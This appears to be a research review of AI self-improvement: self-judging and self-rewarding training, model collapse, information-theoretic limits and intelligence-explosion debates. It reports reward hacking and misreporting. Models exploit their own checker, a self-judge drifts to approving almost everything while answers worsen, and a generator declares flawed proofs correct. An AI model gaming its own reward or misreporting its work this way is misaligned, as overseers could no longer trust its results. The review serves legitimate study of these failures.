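He et al., whose runs with intrinsic rewards nearly all got worse eventually, also tried rewarding a model based on its own yes-or-no verdicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, where the solver writes an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one solution is 25 × 4 − 6. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt to check the numbers and the result, and it got the reward if its verdict was "True".

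Accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles rose much higher than when the reward was the model's confidence, measured as the average log probability of its answer. Around update 200, the model's verdicts on its own work became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model starting to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout.

After the recovery, more than half of the verdicts were right. That alone is weak evidence, because once most answers are correct, a checker that approves everything is also right more than half the time. The rising success rate is better evidence, since a model learns nothing from such a checker.

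He and colleagues class this reward as external, alongside compilers and proof checkers. They argue that whether an expression equals 94 does not depend on the model's confidence, and that such a check stays reliable as the answers become more sophisticated. This is true of a calculator, but in the experiment the model did the checking itself, and the dip around update 200 shows that the quality of its judgments changed during training. The method is better described as self-rewarding on a task that the model can check fairly well.

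The results of even this simple check depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, the one with instructions to reject malformed expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-trained version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### Approving everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they trained a model to follow detailed instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, and the reward was the share the judge marked as met. When Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, both wrote and judged the answers, its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. The judge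 had drifted towards marking almost every requirement as met, so the reward rose as the answers got worse.

Dash and colleagues name two causes. One is that the writer and the judge have the same biases, so the answers that the model most readily writes are also the ones it is most likely to overrate. The other comes from the shared weights. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that it approves that answer. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)q(y) over all answers, and a small update changes it by about

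Σ q(y) · Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) · Δq(y)

The first term is the gain from writing answers that the judge already prefers. The second is the gain from a more lenient judge, and it is zero when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and approves all of those and half of the wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.8. Getting 70% right would raise this to 0.85, but approving everything would raise it to 1.

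Freezing the judge removes only the second cause. With a frozen copy of the original model as judge, Command R7B neither collapsed nor improved, scoring 73.8% after 200 updates. It reached 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and 87.2% with a program that checked the requirements exactly. Command R7B was evidently too poor a judge of these answers to improve from its own judgments. Its poor judging may explain much of the contrast with Countdown, since a program can check the requirements in both tasks.

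To stabilise self-judging, Dash and colleagues also train the model as a judge. It trains on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers when repeated verdicts on them clearly favour "Yes" or "No". If an answer fails the checklist as a whole, a penalty also makes the model less likely to give a "Yes" on any item that received at least one.

With eight verdicts per item, the full method reached 77.0% after 100 updates, a gain of about three points. Leaving out the recent answers and using three verdicts gave 75.6%. A stronger penalty lowered that to 74.8%, probably because it also suppressed correct approvals. The runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts.

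### A judge trained by mathematicians

The most ambitious attempt to train a self-judging model focused on proofs in ordinary language, which cannot be checked against an answer key or directly by Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them.

The researchers first wrote marking criteria, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a broadly sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model, called the verifier, to describe the faults in a proof and give it a score. If the verifier's score was s′ and the mathematicians' was s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

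A verifier can earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score for a fault it invented. Mathematicians therefore also scored a set of the verifier's criticisms, which was the second use of human judgment in the training. A meta-verifier learned from these scores to judge whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score, and the verifier's reward was multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had also used a second layer of judgment, but without expert scores to train it.

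The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement and also supplied the reward for it, so the measurement isn't independent.

Next, a generator learned to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

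reward = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. With a perfect self-assessment, a complete proof earns 1 and a fatally flawed one earns 0.24. A flawed proof that the generator marks as complete earns 0. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. This stage used no human scoring, although the verifier and meta-verifier had both been trained on human scores.

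As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new labelled proofs. People labelled them at first, with the verifier's analyses as a guide. Shao and colleagues then automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every reported fault several times, and the majority decides whether the criticism is valid.
3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough valid criticisms support that score. If no valid fault turns up, it receives 1.
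4. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps a verifier find subtle errors. If one analysis finds an error 5% of the time, 64 independent analyses will find it at least once 96% of the time. But if 5% of analyses also report a fault that doesn't exist, 96% of perfect proofs will receive at least one false criticism. The meta-verifier has to remove these false criticisms, which should be easier than finding faults from scratch. Repetition doesn't help with errors that the verifier can never detect.

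The automated labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Quality checks still used human judgment, and the automated labels agreed well with those of experts.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best. It repeated the checking and rewriting for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed every check, and when it failed, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

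These results are strong evidence that a trained model can judge its own proofs well enough to improve them. They are less informative about whether the cycle could sustain itself, because both judges had learned from experts before the rounds without human labels began, and Shao and colleagues do not report separately how much those last rounds added.

### Labels without experts

A proof checker can supply some of the labels that DeepSeek got from mathematicians. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, and Lean's verdicts serve as labels for the steps in the ordinary-language version. Training on 10,634 such proofs raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% after training on the human labels in PRM800K. The test proofs came from the same process as the training data, which probably favours the new method,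 but it also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits to produce labels.

Reference solutions are another substitute. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in a solution until it sees a correct one. They therefore use self-distillation to train a judge instead of a solver. The teacher sees the reference solution, and the student learns to give the same verdict and criticism without it.

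Qwen3-8B then revised its answers for up to 20 rounds using the trained judge's feedback. On mathematics problems that it usually failed, its accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained judge. On science questions that it had failed every time in an earlier test, its accuracy was 21.0% with the trained judge, 2.1% with an untrained judge, and 1.5% when it gave a single answer without a judge. Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with choosing among the same number of separate answers. Revision did better for two of three versions of the answering model, and the exception had been trained only to get its first answer right.

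Training the judge on right-or-wrong verdicts alone helped only slightly, so the content of the criticism seems to matter. A reward from a meta-verifier also had little effect, but Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier because they had no access to DeepSeek's. An expert-trained meta-verifier might still help.

They also trained the answering model to use the feedback. They started from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and rewarded it when its final revision matched the known answer. These are accuracies in per cent:

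| Training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Revision with the model's own untrained feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Revision with the trained judge's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The first answers improved even though the reward depended on the last one. Most of that improvement also occurred with untrained feedback, so practice at revising seems to have mattered more than the better judge. Wu and Raghunathan describe the version with untrained feedback as using no reference solutions, but its reward still required known final answers. They ran only one round of this training.

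### Learning to answer by learning to judge

Training a model only to judge can improve its answers as much as training it to answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems and used reference answers to label the results. Each model then judged whether its own answers were right and was rewarded only for correct judgments. Every batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving everything would earn only half the available reward.

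The table shows results after 1,000 updates, in per cent. The first three columns of figures give average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The last three give accuracy at judging another model's solutions:

| Model | Trained to answer | Trained to judge | Alternating | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
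| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter version used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become better at noticing its own errors and so used less text on unnecessary checks. In a test with planted mistakes, it recovered more often than the other versions.

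The researchers conclude that learning to answer doesn't make a model a better judge. That holds for the two smaller models, but training the largest model to answer improved its judging by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 points from training it to judge. The gains in answering also seem small for the smallest model. With majority voting on MATH-500, the untrained version scored 52.2%, the one trained to answer 54.2% and the one trained to judge 55.2%.

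Alternating between training a model to answer and training it to judge beat training it only to answer at every model size. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar schedule, which switches to training on judging when answering stops improving, and reports faster training and better answers.

### A judge that changes with the solver

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the loop of a challenger and a solver. The judge keeps training on pairs of answers, and how the two answers were produced, rather than the judge's own scores, determines which one it should prefer.

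In one kind of pair, the solver's answer is better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other kind, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is better than the one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That share was above half from the fourth round on and later reached 70% to 80%.

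With Qwen3-4B-Base, scores kept rising through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, peaked in the second. The table gives average scores at each method's best round:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

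Chu and colleagues describe the method as starting from zero data, but its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences from outside the loop. With the judge frozen, the method still achieved about four fifths of its full gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. Retraining the judge mattered most after the third round, when progress with the frozen one levelled off. The solver made 15 updates per round, or 150 over ten rounds, whereas He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run took roughly 1,000 to collapse.

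### Outside information and length of training

| Method | Outside information | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown verdicts | Rules in the checking prompt | More than 200 updates |
| Soft-SVeRL | Checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and labelled examples | 100 updates |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and criticisms | Several rounds, the last two without human labels |
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions and known answers | One round of training the solver with the judge |
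| Training only to judge | Reference answers | 1,000 updates |
| J-Zero | An existing reward model | Ten rounds, or 150 solver updates |

Only the Countdown experiment used neither labels nor a judge trained elsewhere, and its check was elementary arithmetic. DeepSeekMath-V2 and J-Zero went furthest in having the training loop label the judge's data, but both started with a judge that had already learned from outside sources. The number of rounds is only a rough basis for comparison, since a round of DeepSeek's training used far more computation than a round of J-Zero's.

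### How reliable the best judges are

Frontier models from mid-2026 were still unreliable judges of difficult proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-marked proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, although it was second-best at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems.

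Kong and colleagues chose proofs that had received inconsistent verdicts when another model judged them repeatedly, so these error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. But the proofs came from a variety of models, and a model may find errors in its own work harder to spot. When the judges also had to identify the errors correctly, the share of invalid proofs they handled correctly fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

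Expert labels still clearly helped. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations, had it check each proof eight times, and accepted only proofs that passed every check. On a separate set of proofs, the model judged validity substantially better than GPT-5.5.

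## Is there a proof that a model cannot improve from its own outputs?

There is no general proof. One theorem shows that a model can't gain new information about the outside world by processing its own outputs, and another shows that a model that keeps copying its own unselected outputs eventually loses variety. But a model can still get better at using what it already knows, and neither theorem applies once something outside the model helps choose among its answers.

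### Information about the world

The general argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much Y reveals about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose a model is trained, and a successor is then trained only on that model's outputs. The successor can't contain more information about any fact in the world than the first model did, however much the first model votes on, grades and rewrites its outputs.

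Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a closed room, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. A model that learns only the report has 0.53 bits of information about the toss, where certainty would take 1 bit. It could write any number of essays about the toss and train a successor on the best of them, but nobody could use those essays to guess the result with more than 90% accuracy. If the successor copies the first model's answer incorrectly 10% of the time, it is right about the coin only 82% of the time and has 0.32 bits. A second witness would help because that report doesn't pass through the first model, and an external verifier helps for the same reason.

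The inequality limits information, not accuracy. It therefore allows sharpening, which can make a model more accurate without telling it anything new.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The inequality also does not account for how much computation a result takes. For example, someone who can add but has never studied sums of odd numbers might notice that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The proof is short, since the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

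The rule that the first n odd numbers sum to n² follows from the rules of arithmetic, so deriving it adds no information in the technical sense. But with the rule, finding the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers takes one multiplication instead of 999 additions. A model that makes mistakes in long sums could derive the rule, train on it, and then answer questions it used to get wrong, though it could not derive how a coin landed.

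*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this gap to the standard theories of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. It proposes a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. For example, a short program determines all the output of a pseudorandom number generator, but the output looks random to an observer without enough computing power to work backwards to the program's starting value.

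Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, accepts this reply and tests it on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s. A program was given the first 16 digits and searched through longer and longer candidate rules. It averaged the predictions of all those that fitted the digits and got 74.8% of the next 64 right. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits got 54.4%. The extra search made the same evidence more useful, although Zenil had also supplied a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right one.

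The information argument is therefore strongest for facts about people, places and experiments, and much weaker for mathematics and code, where the rules already determine the answers. Most self-training experiments are in these two subjects.

### Why repeated copying loses variety

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model in a series trains on text from the one before. In the resulting decline, which they call "model collapse", rare material disappears first and the outputs later become much less varied. Models that can't represent the true distribution and training that doesn't find the best fit both contribute, but finite samples alone are enough to cause it.

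Suppose you measure the heights of 100 people and fit a bell curve with some variance (a measure of spread). You then draw 100 artificial heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those alone, and repeat. Each new variance equals the old one times a random factor that averages 1, and repeatedly multiplying a number by such factors usually shrinks it. For example, if the factor were 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, one of each would leave 75% of the variance, and ten of each would leave about 6%.

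Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with a fixed sample size, the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The typical variance halves about every 70 generations with 100 samples per generation, and about every 700,000 generations with a million. Rare items can disappear much sooner. An item with a one-in-a-million chance per sample is missing from a million samples 37% of the time, and a model that copies those samples exactly can never produce it again.

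The researchers also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by training each generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well, but still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so may have caused some of the narrowing.

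### Keeping the real data

The height example discards the real measurements after the first fit. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each generation keeps all earlier data, including the original. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the sets accumulated.

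For linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship, they prove that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the contribution of generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², because new data make up an ever smaller part of the whole. They also consider training sets that grow at the same rate but contain only the latest model's output. This table shows the total error, in multiples of the first generation's:

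| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest synthetic data, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Latest synthetic data, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Only the last total has a limit, about 1.64. More synthetic data slows the decline, but stopping it in this model requires keeping the original data.

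However, accumulation can limit error without improving the model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that it can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, because synthetic data come to dominate. The paper also describes an alternative that combines the real data with only the latest synthetic data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. Error can also keep rising despite accumulation, as it slowly did in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on images of faces.

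Repeatedly training learners on one another's output doesn't always destroy structure in the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified mathematical model in which such learners can settle on a structured set of data. The networks in that model are much simpler than language models.

### Selecting with a verifier

To improve rather than decline, a self-training loop needs some way to favour better outputs. Even a poor verifier can provide this, as long as it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If a model is right a quarter of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, each verdict provides only about 0.09 bits of information about whether an answer is right, but a loop can collect millions of verdicts. If the verdicts come from outside the model, its improvement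 is no longer limited by the information it already has.

Gains continue only if the verifier can still tell right from wrong among the answers kept in earlier rounds. A verifier that repeats the same mistakes eventually stops helping, as happened within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues' models judged themselves. Even a perfect verifier can't bring back an answer that the model no longer produces, so selection can restore lost accuracy without restoring lost variety.

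Zenil compared a closed loop with a loop that received outside evidence, using the same hidden rules as before. A program started with eight true digits and added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. When it generated each new digit from the rule it currently favoured, it ended with 53.8% accuracy on a 64-digit continuation, barely better than guessing. When it received true digits from random positions, it reached 99.0%. In both cases its rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so that fit did not indicate progress. Zenil calls the source of true digits a verifier, but it supplied new data instead of judging the program's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a judge has to be.

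### Repeated self-training on OLMo-2

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested copying without selection on larger language models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It started each text without a prompt or from 3 or 64 tokens of its original training data.

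The table shows the average score on six benchmarks (in per cent) and the perplexity on the original training data, before training and after each round. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Real tokens in prompt | Average score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 → 59.5 → 58.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.34 → 11.65 → 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 → 59.2 → 58.7 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.64 → 11.79 → 11.99 |
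| 7B | 64 | 59.9 → 59.8 → 59.5 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 11.50 → 11.79 → 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 → 64.5 → 64.2 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 9.32 → 9.96 → 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 → 64.6 → 64.0 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 9.64 → 9.86 → 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 → 64.0 → 63.9 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 9.63 → 9.88 → 10.12 |

After three rounds, both measures were worse for both models with every kind of prompt. The only improvement was in the 13B model's perplexity after one round without a prompt, and it may not be real. In a separate control experiment with the same setup, perplexity rose slightly instead, from 10.50 to 10.60.

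The control experiment replaced the synthetic text with a billion tokens of data from OLMo-2's next training stage. This raised the 7B model's average score from 59.9% to 60.6% and lowered both models' perplexity, so the training procedure wasn't at fault. But the 13B model's average didn't change, so the benchmark results are less informative for that model. Selecting synthetic text by perplexity, which the model itself computes, didn't help either. The 7B model's average was between 59.5% and 59.9% whether it trained on the third of the texts with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

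Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the drop in scores, and they consider the text's poor quality a major cause of the drop. They call the result model collapse, but the losses were only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. They also suggest that self-improvement in other experiments came from outside intelligence, namely human-designed pipelines. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it included no such pipeline.

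### When the outside signal fades

Zenil's argument concerns the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making further improvements. Let P be the true distribution of data and Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds. In each round, a share α_t of the training data comes from outside and the rest from the model. With unlimited data and perfect fitting,

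Q_(t+1) = α_t · P + (1 − α_t) · Q_t

If α_t is always zero and data is unlimited, the model reproduces itself exactly. With only N samples per round, variety, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average to 1 − 1/N of its previous value each round.

The January 2026 version of the paper claimed that collapse follows whenever α_t tends to zero, as it might if a system relied less and less on outside data. The current version withdraws that claim, because a shrinking share can still provide enough correction in total. Each round multiplies the remaining initial error by 1 − α_t. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the initial error remains after nine rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero because the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and more than half of the initial error always remains.

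This correction assumes perfect fitting. If every round also adds a random error of fixed size, a constant outside share keeps the total error bounded, but a share that shrinks to zero eventually cannot. The original claim therefore holds for loops whose fitting errors don't also shrink.

Few real training methods match these assumptions:

| Training loop | Outside signal during training | Copies unselected outputs? |
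| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 without prompts | None | Yes |
| Self-rewarding, majority votes or confidence | Usually questions, but no answers | No |
| Answer keys, test suites or proof checkers | A check on each answer | No |
| Pre-training on a web that includes AI text | New human text | Partly |

Self-rewarding and majority voting closely resemble Zenil's closed loop, because no outside signal shows which answers are right. But they change the model by selecting among its outputs, so his theorems about copying don't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. In the January version, Zenil argued that a learned judge would collapse just as the model it trains does, but he didn't prove it. In the current version, he accepts that loops with reward models need their own analysis.

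Zenil concludes that open-ended improvement requires a system to build explicit hypotheses, such as programs, equations or causal models, and test them against something it doesn't control. In his view, a language model that does this with tools meets the requirement. According to the paper's subtitle, "the Singularity is not near" without such methods, but the theorems can't support a forecast about systems that already write programs and run tests.

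### Agents that change their own design

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a different kind of self-improvement, in which a system edits its own learning machinery, for example by adding a memory, changing its architecture or rewriting the rule by which it approves edits. The paper examines when such a system can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

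Wang and colleagues use a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A system meets it if, with enough examples, its error is very likely to be close to the lowest that its family of possible predictors allows, whatever the source of the examples. This depends on the family's capacity, or VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. They prove that a self-modifying system stays learnable if and only if all the predictors its edits could reach, taken together, have a limited capacity.

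One of the paper's examples is a system that separates points on a line into two classes using a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best possible fit to the training data. With degree 19, the system can fit any labels on 20 different points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly. If it keeps raising the degree because the fit improves, its capacity grows without limit.

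They also give a rule that prevents this. Let ε be the largest likely gap between a predictor's error on a separate validation set and its true error. The system accepts an edit only if the new design stays within a capacity limit fixed in advance and lowers the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin. The two measurements can be off by at most 2ε in total, so every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ.

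The result is therefore partly a proof that self-improvement can work, and it also shows where improvement stops. If the true error starts at 30%, the best predictor within the limit has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 edits. The validation examples must come from outside the system, and the system must not be able to weaken the rule. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved how to protect the rule.

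The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed source, and it concerns worst-case guarantees. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues note that deep learning often works far better than such guarantees would predict. Any system with fixed memory has finite capacity, so the practical concern is capacity that grows faster than the supply of data.

### Theorems and extrapolations

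None of these theorems settles whether a model whose knowledge already implies the right answer can become more accurate by selecting among its own answers. Fu and colleagues' guarantee for self-rewarding doesn't either, because it concerns consistency, not correctness.

| Theorem | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- |
| A closed loop can't add information about the outside world. | A model can't become better at anything by using its own outputs. |
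| Endless copying from finite samples, without the original data, destroys variety. | AI-generated text on the web will make future models collapse. |
| Accumulating data keeps the error of linear models within a limit. | Large language models can train on their own text without harm. |
| A system that learns only by copying its own outputs has nothing to direct it towards improvement. | An intelligence explosion is not near. |
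| Unlimited growth in capacity removes a worst-case guarantee of learning. | Systems that redesign themselves will stop learning. |

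## What do these limits imply about AI systems raising their own capability?

These limits make it unlikely that a model could raise its own capability very far using only its own judgment. They don't rule out rapid self-improvement, because an AI system that does research can get information from outside itself by running programs, scoring experiments and training new models. By late 2026 such systems were already speeding up AI development, mostly on goals that people could measure.

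### The sceptical argument

The case against an intelligence explosion from current methods goes roughly like this:

1. A loop that runs on a model's own judgment soon stops producing gains, and may lose some of them again.
2. An intelligence explosion would require good judgment in areas without cheap outside checks, such as deciding which research problems are worth pursuing.
3. Progress will therefore stay tied to experiments, new data and people.

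Zenil defends the argument by analyzing closed loops, while Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, start from practice. They observe that recent gains from reinforcement learning are concentrated in mathematics, code and formal proof, where checks are easy and reliable, and call the lack of such checks elsewhere the field's binding constraint. Kellogg, in *Recursive Improvement* (2025), reached a similar view from an experiment in which a model used majority votes to teach itself to multiply longer and longer numbers. He expected such loops to reach top scores on most benchmarks, because benchmark problems have clear answers and often increase in difficulty in small steps. He wrote that this would look like "insane progress" but would not be a singularity.

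On the other side, Davidson and Eth (2025) describe an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI software even if the amount of hardware stays fixed. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, there is a 51% chance of a version in which better research judgment is enough to keep progress accelerating. Schaul argues that even a closed system could master any capability if its feedback is informative and points at the right target, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Chen, Wang and Qu read most of the experimental literature as a study of what happens when the first two conditions fail.

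The sceptical argument also doesn't establish that progress will be slow. A laboratory can depend entirely on experiments and still double its rate of progress by running more of them or choosing them better. To show that this dependence makes progress slow, a sceptic must also show that AI can't help laboratories get more from their experiments, data and people.

### Weak judgment and fresh starts

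Experiments on small models support the first premise. Self-graded training levelled off within a few rounds, rewards for agreement or confidence often ended in reward collapse, and self-play reached plateaus even with a perfect checker. Chen, Wang and Qu also cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own text for ten rounds. New information per round fell by 55%, and one outside check in the third round made the text start changing again. This is weaker evidence than falling accuracy, because a text can also stop changing when it has become good.

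But poor judgment is not worthless. Reddy and Karmakar consider a model that writes N candidate answers and a judge that picks the one it scores highest. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between them, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

ρ · E[highest of N] ≈ ρ√(2 ln N)

measured in standard deviations above the average answer. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gets half the benefit that a perfect judge would. It can make up the difference with more candidates, but the price is steep: matching a perfect judge that chooses among 16 answers takes about 2,700.

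In this calculation, the judge's errors are random, so a bad judge slows progress without reversing it. Real judges make systematic errors that a search can find. Reddy and Karmakar showed this with a toy task of guessing short hidden programs. When they selected candidate programs by running them, the average score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When a judge looked only at surface features, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. In a larger version of the task, the score with this judge levelled off instead of falling. Language models that judged solutions to ordinary programming problems also did worse as the number of candidates grew, but the decline was significantly smaller for a stronger judge than for a weak one.

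In a reinforcement learning run with a fixed reward model, the share of reward confirmed by execution fell by 90%. When Reddy and Karmakar kept refitting the reward model with test results for 10% of the answers, the true reward ended about six times as high as with the fixed model. If this holds at larger scale, a self-improvement loop may need only occasional outside evidence. Chen, Wang and Qu write that nobody has yet established the minimum needed.

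A stalled loop can also restart from a better model. A new pretraining run or new data changes what the model has learned, and Song and colleagues found that the relative advantage of judging over answering mostly rose with model size, so a larger model may have more to gain from the next loop. This is a good reply to the first premise, because no developer has to keep running one loop on one model. But much of the conclusion still holds, since a new pretraining run requires computing power and data. AI systems can still affect how soon the next run happens and how well it goes.

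Whether the results from small models carry over to larger ones is less clear. Most of the controlled experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders know only what the frontier laboratories publish about their methods. Scale clearly helps with simple checks, as the SAT results showed. But in Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted most invalid proofs, and frontier models have made little visible progress at judging research ideas.

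### The parts of research that a program can check

Much of AI research consists of writing code that either runs or doesn't, and of training models whose scores a program can calculate, so the second premise overstates how much of the work is judgment. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to programs and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. It has found faster matrix-multiplication code, better data-centre scheduling and simpler circuits for AI chips, which Google has used in its own AI infrastructure. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the clearest existing case of AI output compounding into AI development.

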